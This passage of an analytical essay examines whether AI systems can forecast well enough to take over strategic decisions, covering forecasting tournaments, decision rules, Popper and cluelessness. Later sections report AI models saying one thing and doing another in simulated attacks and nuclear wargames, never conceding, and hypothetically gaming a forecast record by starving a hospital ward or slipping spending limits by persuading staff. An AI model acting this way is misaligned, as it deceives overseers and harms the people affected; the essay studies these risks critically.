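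AI may also be able to simulate more complicated situations than people can. According to research that Sotala cites, people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how events will unfold. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy, but he did not foresee that the government would be more cautious about closing unproductive factories than it had promised. A computer model could include that caution along with thousands of other variables.

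Adding variables doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because the modeller can get each one wrong. Sotala's better evidence suggests that forecasts could improve a lot without many more variables. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, identified the first superforecasters, whose forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. The superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more variables, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions.

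Under the horizon formula, if errors on those questions had doubled every twenty days, superforecasters would have needed starting information about 1,000 times as accurate as ordinary forecasters' to forecast 200 days further ahead. They had no such advantage, so chaos probably wasn't what limited the ordinary forecasters, and their forecasts could have been much better. It is less clear how much the superforecasters' forecasts could be improved.

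Sotala also cites a long-term study of exceptionally able young people. About 1% of the general population had earned a patent. Among participants in the top 1% of ability, the share was 3.8% in the lowest quarter and 7.5% in the highest. It was 19% in a group with one-in-10,000 ability. The benefits of intelligence seem to continue to the top of the human range. But patents reward inventions that others can examine within a few years, so Barak and Edelman could accept these figures without changing their view of long-range strategy.

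An AI could gain an advantage by responding better to events, even if it sees no further ahead than its rivals. Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility. Chess experts can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, but they beat novices by responding better to each new position. Superforecasters showed no ability to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Sotala reports that they could answer questions about what would follow, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. An AI system could be as surprised by a crisis as its rivals and still understand the consequences sooner.

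### How the gap between AI and people could settle the question

Researchers could test these views by giving people and AI systems the same questions on the same day, with deadlines from one month to ten years away, and comparing both with forecasts based only on past frequencies. If Barak and Edelman are right, any AI lead will peak and then almost disappear as the deadlines get longer, and better models will move that point only slightly later. If Sotala is right, better models should keep a clear lead on questions with deadlines several years away.

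To test whether machines have limits that humans don't, researchers could take start-ups that most investors have just turned down and ask people and AI systems how likely each is to succeed. If Felin and Sako are right, people should do better, and newer AI models should not close the gap. The test would need many companies, because if 2% succeed, a sample of 1,000 contains only about twenty successes. It should also include everyone's forecasts, since comparing AI only with the one investor who believed in the next Airbnb would repeat the mistake of comparing a machine with Galileo.

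Existing evidence does not settle the question. AI has no clear lead over the best human forecasters on short-range questions about world events, so nobody can yet measure how such a lead would change as forecasts look further ahead. Daily weather forecasting fits Barak and Edelman's view better, because AI models have improved forecasts within the usual horizon but have not produced reliable daily forecasts a month ahead. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives Sotala some support, because skill still mattered in forecasts almost three years ahead.

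If AI's lead over people shrank as forecasts reached further ahead, both might be reaching the limit of what can be predicted, or AI might have had too little practice at long-range forecasting. Barak and Edelman suggest studying how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning in models of different sizes. Researchers could do this in a strategy game, where a simulated century takes hours and they can control how much happens by chance. If larger models kept improving at long-range play even when chance played a big part, lack of practice would be the more likely explanation.

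## What a strategic decision needs from a forecast

The case against handing strategic decisions to AI assumes that good strategy requires prediction. How much prediction a decision needs depends on the options.

### When a slightly better forecast changes the choice

Suppose a lorry maker is considering a factory for hydrogen lorries, which will sell only if a network of hydrogen filling stations appears within five years. The company can build the full factory now, or it can rent a small workshop and expand later if the stations appear. Its profits, in millions of dollars, would be:

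| Plan | Stations appear | No stations |
|---|---|---|
| Full factory | +100 | −100 |
| Workshop first | +50 | −10 |

The workshop earns less if the stations appear, because mass production then starts late. If the probability of the stations is *p*, the expected profits are

full factory: 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100

workshop first: 50*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 10.

The two are equal when 140*p* = 90, so *p* is about 64%. The company can therefore decide without knowing whether the stations will appear, as long as it knows whether their probability is above or below 64%.

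If the evidence supports a probability of 70% but the company believes 60%, it will choose the workshop and give up $8 million in expected profit. If the evidence supports 20% and the company believes 50%, the mistake costs nothing, because the workshop is the better plan either way. Yet the harmless mistake adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score (lower is better), while the expensive one adds only 0.01. So a forecaster's average score is a poor guide to what its forecasts are worth to this company.

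Even modest forecasting skill can be valuable. Suppose the company knows only that such networks appear 60% of the time. It will choose the workshop and expect to earn $26 million. Now suppose it hires a consultant who is equally likely to forecast 80% or 40%, and whose forecasts are well calibrated. After a forecast of 80%, the company builds the factory and expects $60 million. After 40%, it rents the workshop and expects $14 million. The average is $37 million, so the advice is worth $11 million, even though it improves the expected Brier score only from 0.24 to 0.20. If the consultant's forecasts were always between 57% and 63%, they would be worth nothing, because the company would choose the workshop every time.

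In this example, the strategic decision requires only a decent estimate of one event's probability. The arguments against complete prediction do not rule out such an estimate, although no current AI system has a track record of forecasting five years ahead.

### Choosing without a probability

If the company trusts no forecast, it can still compare the two plans by their regret, which is how far each falls short of the best plan in hindsight. If the stations appear, the workshop earns $50 million less than the factory would have, and if they don't, the factory loses $90 million more than the workshop would have. These are the largest regrets possible for each plan. Under the minimax regret rule, the company should choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, so it should start with the workshop.

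The rule doesn't use probabilities, even good ones. If the stations were 95% likely, the factory's expected profit would be $90 million and the workshop's $47 million, but the rule would still select the workshop.

It can also give a different answer when someone adds an option that nobody should take. Suppose an adviser mentions a double-sized factory that would earn $200 million or lose $200 million. The regrets become:

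| Plan | Regret if stations appear | Regret if no stations | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double factory | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Full factory | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workshop first | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The rule now favours the full factory, although nothing about the factory or the workshop has changed. A human or AI adviser who writes the list of options could use this to influence the decision.

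The rule also does not remove the need for foresight. Somebody still has to realise that the lorries depend on filling stations, and has to estimate what each plan would earn with and without those stations. Those estimates are conditional forecasts and may be as doubtful as the missing probability.

### Whether one-off events have usable probabilities

The economist Frank Knight gave the classic reason for distrusting probabilities in business. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, as a fire insurer does with houses. He used "uncertainty" for situations where they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. Most strategic decisions are uncertain in this sense.

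Knight nevertheless thought that the distinction makes no difference to how someone acts in an isolated case. The person expresses their estimate as a probability and treats it like any other probability. The distinction matters more to an organisation that faces many cases, because an insurer, for example, can rely on losses averaging out.

Knight added that a sensible person rarely treats a case as isolated, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. So the 64% threshold suits a company that makes many decisions of this size and can absorb the losses. If losing $100 million would bankrupt the lorry maker, it should demand a much higher probability before building the factory.

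Forecasting tournaments have weakened the claim that unique events have no usable probabilities. No two elections or ceasefires are alike, but superforecasters and AI systems give them probabilities that are much more accurate than chance. Tournaments can measure this because they score each forecaster over many judgements, which don't have to be about similar events. Knight anticipated this approach when he wrote that one person's decisions can form a class, and that the errors within it partly cancel out. He thought the method worked only "within narrow limits", and this is still true for long-range forecasts because few of them have known outcomes.

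### Testing a plan against many futures

When the people involved can't agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities, they face what researchers call deep uncertainty. One of the main methods for dealing with it grew out of arguments about computer models of war at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to use combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying the simulations were for insight rather than prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight could come from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

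Robust decision making was RAND's eventual answer. According to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, its aim is "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". In outline, it works like this:

1. The people involved list their goals, their options and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
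3. They look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those failures, often by adding warning signs to watch for and actions to take if the signs appear, and then test it again.

Lempert illustrates the method with policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The original study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. Its model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technologies would become cheaper. The researchers ran it for 1,611 futures. All of them matched economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. If climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily, the tax alone did best, though only slightly better than the combination. Otherwise the combination did best. A government could therefore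 favour the combination without deciding which future was most likely.

The lorry maker's directors could use the same approach when they disagree. If one thinks the stations have a 20% chance and another thinks 50%, they can stop arguing, because both should choose the workshop. If their estimates are 50% and 80%, the disagreement affects the decision, and evidence about the stations is worth paying for.

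The method's main weakness is that it tests a plan only against futures the model can produce, so it misses dangers nobody thought to include. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds can also bring probabilities back unnoticed, because it treats every future as equally likely. A plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 futures is still risky if the other 100 are the likely ones. Analysts measure robustness in several ways, which can rank the same plans differently. Detailed models are expensive, and there has been little research on whether the method improves decisions.

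### What it is worth to keep an option open

The workshop is attractive because it lets the company decide again later, a benefit economists call option value. If the stations have a 50% chance of appearing, the full factory has an expected profit of zero, the same as doing nothing. The workshop's expected profit is $20 million, which comes entirely from being able to expand if the stations appear and stop if they don't.

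Compared with the factory, the workshop saves $90 million if there are no stations and gives up $50 million if there are. The company should therefore build the factory only if the probability is above

90 / (90 + 50) ≈ 64%.

If a rival would take most of the market while the company was still in its workshop, expanding late might earn only $10 million instead of $50 million. By choosing the workshop, the company would then give up $90 million if the stations appeared, and the threshold would fall to 90 / (90 + 90) = 50%. Being able to expand later is worth less when a rival could take the market first, so a good forecast matters more.

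An option is also useless if the information needed to use it arrives too late. The lorry maker can see whether anyone is building filling stations, but a fishing fleet may not learn that it has caught too many cod until the stock has collapsed, when it is too late to reverse the decision. People who give authority to an AI system may likewise discover too late that they want to take it back.

### Popper's case for small reforms

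Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, and he proposed a way to govern without such predictions, which he called piecemeal social engineering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his political philosophy describes it as changing one institution at a time to deal with a specific problem, such as unemployment, then watching the effects and adjusting. Popper contrasted this with "utopian" engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Every reform has unintended effects, and a government has some chance of tracing them to their cause only if it doesn't change everything at once.

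Soviet collectivisation of agriculture is a clear example of what Popper feared. The government took over farming across the country, harvests fell sharply, and about ten million people died. Yet when Popper wrote his main political books, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. If Popper could misapply his own distinction to such an important case, officials cannot expect to use it reliably to judge which reforms are small enough.

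Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, also finds the distinction hard to maintain, and adds that Popper's method works better for means than for ends. Trial and error can show whether a new benefit reduces poverty, but not how much freedom or growth a country should give up to reduce it.

*Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering* (Afisi, 2020) discusses another common criticism, that the approach is conservative. Some changes also don't work in small steps. A country can't switch from driving on the left to driving on the right one type of vehicle at a time. Trial and error needs results while there is still time to use them. If a pension reform takes twenty years to show its effects, a government that waits for them will get two corrections in forty years.

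### Control as a substitute for prediction

Knight listed "control of the future" alongside better prediction as a way to reduce uncertainty. Someone balancing a broomstick on one hand can't predict which way it would fall if left alone, and doesn't need to, because small hand movements correct each wobble before it grows. Some chaotic systems can be controlled in the same way. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a billionfold in thirty days, but someone who can fully correct it each evening never faces more than one doubling.

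In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2020) model a decision-maker who repeatedly adjusts to a changing environment, with a cost for each adjustment. They found that short-run forecasts can be much more important than long-run ones, even when adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts this decision-maker with a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't replant, and who therefore needs a forecast for the whole season.

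Suppose a town needs a sea wall and the sea may rise by between 30 centimetres and a metre this century. If builders can raise the wall every ten years, the town needs only a rough forecast for the next ten years. If the foundations can't carry a higher wall later, the town has to choose the final height now, and an error in the long-range forecast could leave it flooded or with a wall far bigger than it needs. The town could also pay for stronger foundations now so that it can raise the wall later if necessary.

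Control can also mean changing the event itself. Suppose the lorry maker believes the stations have a 55% chance of being built. The workshop is then the better plan, with an expected profit of $23 million. For $10 million, the company could help build the first stations and raise the chance to 80%. The full factory would then have an expected profit of $60 million, or $50 million after paying for the stations. The company would gain more by helping to build the stations than by getting a slightly better forecast.

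An AI system that corrects its mistakes quickly could gain the advantage that Sotala expects from responding better to events. But it also needs good measurements, enough power to change things and time to act. Speed helps little if each result takes ten years to arrive, and not at all if the first serious mistake can't be corrected.

Control over people raises a different objection. Instead of building stations, the lorry maker could persuade the government to ban diesel lorries. Its customers would become much easier to predict because they would have less choice. Popper objected to planners who start out wanting a society fit for people and end up trying to "mould" the people to fit the society. His practical objection was that such planning needs great power, and people who live under it are afraid to criticise it. The planners then stop hearing about their mistakes and can't correct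 them.

### Cluelessness about the distant future

Flexible plans deal with consequences that somebody will notice and can still change. But many effects of an action come long after the person who took it has died. Greaves asks in *Cluelessness* whether these effects leave us with no idea which actions are best.

The problem arises even for tiny acts. If you stop to help an elderly woman across the road, you delay her, yourself and other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which child they have. Everything that child and the child's descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping. The number of people affected grows with each generation, so the effects don't fade.

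Greaves argues that random good and bad effects cancel only partly. If 10,000 effects each add or subtract one unit of good at random, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800. The unforeseen effects of helping the woman will almost certainly outweigh the help itself, and they are about as likely to be bad as good. So we can't be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better than not helping her.

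Greaves doesn't find this troubling, because a sensible person chooses by expected value. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. These possibilities cancel exactly in expectation, leaving only the benefit we can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

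The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of 50%, or divide them into ten colours and give it 10%. Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. The two stories about the dictator are exact mirror images, so there is no doubt about how to divide the possibilities. This seems right, and doctors rely on a similar principle when they interpret medical trials.

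Complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when there are definite reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects than another, different reasons to expect it to have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves gives the example of donating to a charity that hands out bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because those children will have children of their own and parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or harmful. Emily Clough has argued that when outsiders pay for health care, governments may do less to provide it and citizens may stop demanding it.

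Suppose the nets do 1 unit of direct good, and their indirect effects are either 5 units of good or 5 units of harm. If the probability that the indirect effects are good is *q*, the expected value of the donation is

1 + 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4,

which is positive only if *q* is above 40%. If the arguments would support any probability from 30% to 60%, the expected value could be anywhere from −1 to +2. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because the arguments on the two sides are not mirror images.

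### How philosophers answer the problem

One reply is that a rational person has to settle on a probability. Someone who settles on 50% should donate and someone who settles on 35% should not, and neither has anything left to be clueless about. Greaves accepts that this may be correct. Its weakness is that the choice then depends on a number, and the person could just as reasonably have chosen a different one.

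Greaves therefore explores the idea that a rational person should keep the whole range of probabilities. That person then needs a rule for choosing when different probabilities in the range favor different acts. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on *every* probability in the range, so donating and not donating are both permissible. But that puts the donor in the position of a donkey between two equally good bales of hay, who can pick either one without worrying. On a stricter rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on *any* probability in the range. Both choices are then forbidden, although the donor has to make one of them. Greaves finds a third rule most promising, on which it is indeterminate whether donating is permissible. That would explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable.

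The most practical reply is that everyone already lives with complex cluelessness. Decisions about going to war, raising taxes, having children or choosing a job have the same structure, and most people make them without a crisis. Greaves raises this doubt about her own account. If people who freeze over every such choice are overreacting, then perhaps donors who freeze are too, or perhaps their discomfort has another source. But a government that is used to making such decisions, and goes to war without much discomfort, may still have no good reason to think the war will make things better.

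### Whether a better forecaster would cure cluelessness

A better forecaster would help with the factual part of the problem, such as how many fewer children parents have when child deaths fall and whether governments cut their health budgets when charities arrive. If good answers narrowed the range for *q* from 30–60% to 45–55%, every probability in the range would favour donating, and the donor would no longer be clueless.

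Better forecasting could also make decisions harder for a while. Many possible effects can be ignored today when choosing between acts, because nobody has a reason to expect them more from one act than from another. A forecaster that discovered such reasons, some on each side, would turn simple cluelessness into complex cluelessness. A donor who cares about the next five centuries also can't wait that long to check whether the machine's forecasts are calibrated.

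The rest of the problem is about values. Suppose an AI system correctly forecasts that a bed net programme will add a million people to the world's population by 2100, and that their lives will be reasonably happy but their countries will be more crowded. One donor thinks a million extra happy lives are a great benefit. Another cares about how well people live, not how many there are. The donors disagree about whether to buy the nets, even though they agree on everything that will happen.

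## Advice, authority and the case for keeping the decision

The case for human control of strategic decisions needs a reason beyond AI's inability to foresee the future, because people cannot foresee it either.

Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment*, an opinion piece from a business-education organisation, accepts that people are no better than machines at predicting politics or financial markets. It still argues that a person should answer for such decisions, because only people can redefine a problem, invent an option with no precedent and take responsibility for a choice whose outcome nobody can know. Its example of invention is Muhammad Ali, the boxer who beat George Foreman in 1974 with a tactic nobody had used before. One exceptional boxer is weak evidence that most executives can invent such options or that machines can't.

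Responsibility is a better reason to leave the decision with people, because it doesn't depend on who forecasts more accurately. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive and voters can remove a minister, but an AI system has no career to lose. The threat of dismissal gives leaders a reason to take care, and removing them lets shareholders or voters change course.

Even so, a board can let managers delegate decisions to AI and still hold them responsible for the results. Some leaders would rather avoid that responsibility. As Duke CE points out, a leader who makes a bad call may lose their career over it, while one who followed an algorithm can blame the supplier. If the board refuses to accept that excuse, its managers will probably delegate only the decisions they are willing to answer for.

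### Whether forecasting skill carries over to strategy

The opposite argument is that whoever forecasts better should decide. AI systems are now roughly level with superforecasters, and if they move ahead, even a small lead would add up over many decisions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit. Even if they are wrong, the argument depends on skill at short questions with known answers carrying over to rare decisions that nobody can score.

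Alexander tried AI advice on a harder kind of question. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked an AI forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes, cost $8 and came with 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody will know before 2040.

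Alexander then asked the two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting money and energy into such a treaty, and he didn't give up hope. He reasoned that the question was too unusual for the systems to be good at, and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on the future of AI before. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. Both reactions seem fair. Nobody has tested these systems on enough similar questions to know whether he was right to reject their forecasts.

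In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested something closer to a business decision. They had AI models and people predict which of 30 American technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise the most. Each model compared every project with every other one twice, for 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines. Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name and the money raised so far.

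In these results, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the outcome | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five picks, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
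| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The best model's lead over the best investor is less certain than it looks. Gemini came first among about twenty models, so luck probably helped it, and the p-value for its lead was 0.063. In a repeat with 26 other projects, the models scored slightly lower, though the strongest mostly stayed near the top. Another AI model wrote the summaries, which may have made them easier for AI to use than for people.

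The managers ordered pairs hardly better than chance, but they spotted most of the big winners (last column). Funds raised ranged from $10 to nearly $482,000, so a venture fund that wanted only the few best projects would have done better with the managers' ranking than with the best investor's, which ordered pairs more accurately.

The tournament supports using AI to screen proposals. It is much weaker evidence that AI could run one of the ventures, because the results arrived within weeks, no competitor reacted to the predictions, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

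In an earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) tested whether AI could write the plan. They took ten business plans that founders had sent to a European accelerator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups. They gave GPT-3.5, an early language model, each founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest. Then 250 people with investment experience each rated one version of every plan, without knowing whether a founder or a machine had written it. The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, but only because they beat the five plans the accelerator had rejected. They did no better than the five it had accepted.

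The same researchers had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores correlated with the judges' scores at 0.52. It agreed with the judges' average more closely than individual judges agreed with one another, but that comparison favors the AI because averages contain less noise than single opinions. Both studies measured whether investors liked a plan or agreed with a score, not whether the companies succeeded.

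### What a forecast leaves open

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that the spread of AI makes people more important in war. According to Georgia Tech, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment here means working out which action best fits one's goals and values. As machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, because a prediction is of little use without them.

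Two commanders can accept the same forecast and give opposite orders. Suppose an AI system correctly forecasts that bombing a bridge will save 100 of the commander's soldiers and kill 40 civilians. A commander who counts every life equally will order the attack. Another, who thinks an army should accept extra risk to spare civilians, may count each civilian death as three soldiers' deaths. The 40 civilian deaths then count as 120, which is more than the 100 soldiers saved, so this commander will not order the attack.

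Someone could tell the system to use the three-to-one ratio and let it decide, which works for this bridge. But the commander may also care about a promise to an ally, ceasefire talks that start next week, and many other things that nobody thought to write down. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that clear judgment and good data are often missing in war, so a military that relies on AI should expect more uncertainty and controversy. This is a strong argument for having people set the goals, but a weaker one for having them choose every means, particularly in business, where a goal such as profit is easier to state.

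The forecasts about the AI treaty also leave the decision open. A 1% chance of success doesn't show that working for a treaty is a waste of money. If the movement's spending would raise the chance from 1% to 2%, it is worthwhile if a treaty would be worth more than 100 times the amount spent. To decide, the movement needs a conditional forecast of how much its spending would change the chance of a treaty. It also needs to decide how much it values a treaty, which isn't a forecasting question.

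Alexander suggests that forecasting could give AI systems a neutral way to form opinions on political questions, since anyone can check which methods predict best. This might work for the factual part of a political opinion, such as whether a carbon tax would cut emissions, but even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle who ought to pay the tax.

### Trusting a delegate whose moves nobody can predict

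Delegation also requires a forecast about the delegate. Someone who hands over a decision would like to know what the system will do with it, and if the system is better at the task than they are, they can't know this in detail. This is Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, from an online guide to AI safety ideas, explains it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

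1. Suppose that Deep Blue's programmers could predict every move it would make.
2. They could then play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves.
3. They couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict every move.

The programmers could still expect Deep Blue to win. Yudkowsky says in *Vingean reflection* that they reached this belief by reasoning about how the program searched through possible moves, which showed that the search was aimed at winning and was effective. Anyone who approves the design of a more capable agent has to rely on this kind of reasoning, because they can't inspect its exact actions beforehand.

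The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in Mind Matters' *How Do We Know What Superintelligent AI Will Do?* that completely safe AI will always be impossible because people can't predict all the decisions of a more intelligent system. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone. People couldn't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, but they knew it wouldn't move a rook diagonally, because the program allowed only legal moves. A company can similarly cap an AI system's spending at $1 million a month without knowing what it will buy. Such limits are less useful against a system that can act in ways the company didn't think to restrict, such as persuading an employee to spend the money.

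Vinge's principle applies to human experts too. A patient can't predict each cut a surgeon will make, but has the operation anyway because the surgeon has a licence, a record of past operations and ordinary reasons to want the patient to live. The rules of chess defined Deep Blue's goal exactly, and each game was over within hours, but a board that tells an AI system to "run the company well" has no exact definition of success and may wait years for the result.

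For the board, asking a system how it would behave is a poor substitute for watching what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that this Anthropic model frequently attacked targets in simulated tests, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

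Watching can also mislead if conditions change. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

GPT-5.2 was so cautious in games without a deadline that it lost them all, but it won 75% of games with one. Its typical peak on the game's escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack). On the last turn of one game with a deadline, its opponent, Gemini, predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear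 war.

The scale also included eight options for making concessions or surrendering. No model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing badly.

These results don't show that people would have done better, because no people played the same game. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged escalation. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, GPT-5.2's reversal is a serious warning for anyone thinking of delegating, because a long record of caution in calm conditions may reveal little about what a system will do under a deadline.

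An AI system can even give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying the country and the wording and putting every version to each model five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), although this may partly reflect real differences in policy.

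An official who uses such a model as an adviser can ask it the same question five times and notice that the answers differ. A model with authority to act may act on its first answer alone. Consistent advice isn't necessarily good advice, though. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these crises and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

### A forecaster with the power to be right

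The philosopher Carissa Véliz worries more about forecasters who make their own predictions come true than about forecasts that turn out wrong. In *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, she tells a story about King Louis XI of France, whose astrologer announced that one of the ladies at court had less than a week to live. He was right. The king suspected that the astrologer had either murdered her or could see the future well enough to be a threat, and planned to have him thrown out of a window. But first he asked when the astrologer would die. "Three days before Your Majesty," the astrologer replied, and the king let him live.

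The astrologer may have gained power by causing what he predicted, and certainly gained it by making the king afraid to act. Véliz concludes that predictions about people are often attempts to control them, and that being able to predict what people will do is a sign of manipulation and tyranny. This goes too far, because most shopkeepers can predict that Saturday will be busier than Tuesday without controlling anyone, and a pollster may correctly predict a landslide the day before a free election.

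She is more convincing when she gives the example of a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to predict because somebody has locked the door. A system with authority can act on its own forecasts, whereas an adviser's forecast usually can't change anything until other people act. Suppose an AI system that runs a hospital predicts that one ward will have poor results, so it moves half of that ward's nurses elsewhere. Losing the nurses makes the ward's results worse, which improves the system's forecasting record. Self-fulfilling forecasts are possible without delegation, but delegation makes them easier to produce and harder to detect. The hospital could use one system to forecast and another to allocate nurses, and judge the second by patients' health.

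The owner of a forecasting system may also have an interest in what people believe. Alexander thinks one advantage of AI forecasters is that they aren't after the user's money, unlike prediction-market traders, who exploit badly worded questions. That may be true of the program, but he reports that companies in this business are making money by betting on prediction markets and shares. A company that sells a forecast while betting on the same event could profit from its customers' reactions. Alexander gives no example of this, but a government relying on such forecasts would have good reason to ask for a list of the company's bets.

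### When everyone hires the same strategist

If one company gains an advantage from an AI strategist, its rivals will want one too. The companies can't all win by predicting one another, because two devices whose questions can vary independently can't both be infallible about each other. Csaszar and colleagues expect that if AI foresight becomes common, companies will compete instead on things such as private data, the questions they ask and how quickly they act on the answers.

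Payne's games show how this kind of competition can go wrong. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale on which all-out nuclear war is 1,000. One turn before the end of a game with a deadline, it interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as fading resolve, and it lost to a sudden nuclear threat. The surprise did more damage because Claude's forecasts had been good enough to make it confident.

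Rivals may also make the same mistakes because they use the same models. In the Kickstarter tournament, the rankings from most of the GPT-5 versions correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study, led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, that put management dilemmas to seven models in 15,000 simulations. One dilemma was whether to use technology to replace workers' tasks or to help workers do them. The models usually favoured the same side regardless of the company's circumstances, and rewording the question often made little difference. The researchers called this "trendslop" because the favoured options matched fashionable management ideas.

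Consulting several models therefore helps less than it seems to. If *n* advisers make errors of the same typical size, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of *r*, then averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to this fraction of what it was:

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*.

Averaging the estimates of ten equally accurate advisers whose errors are unrelated cuts the error variance to 10% of a single adviser's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to 91%, so the other nine opinions add almost nothing.

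Shared errors are more dangerous for a whole economy than for any one company. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of making a ruinous mistake this year. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. If all ten follow the same model, that chance is 5%, because one mistake by the model ruins them all. Human managers also copy one another. The Esade researchers compared the models to junior consultants who repeat whatever is popular, but no consultant advises as many companies as a leading AI model could.

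### What people lose when they buy the answer

Harford argues that making a forecast is often valuable for reasons other than the number it produces. He compares it to writing an essay, where a student who uses a language model may get an excellent essay but misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. Similarly, a scenario-planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the future in an organised way. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

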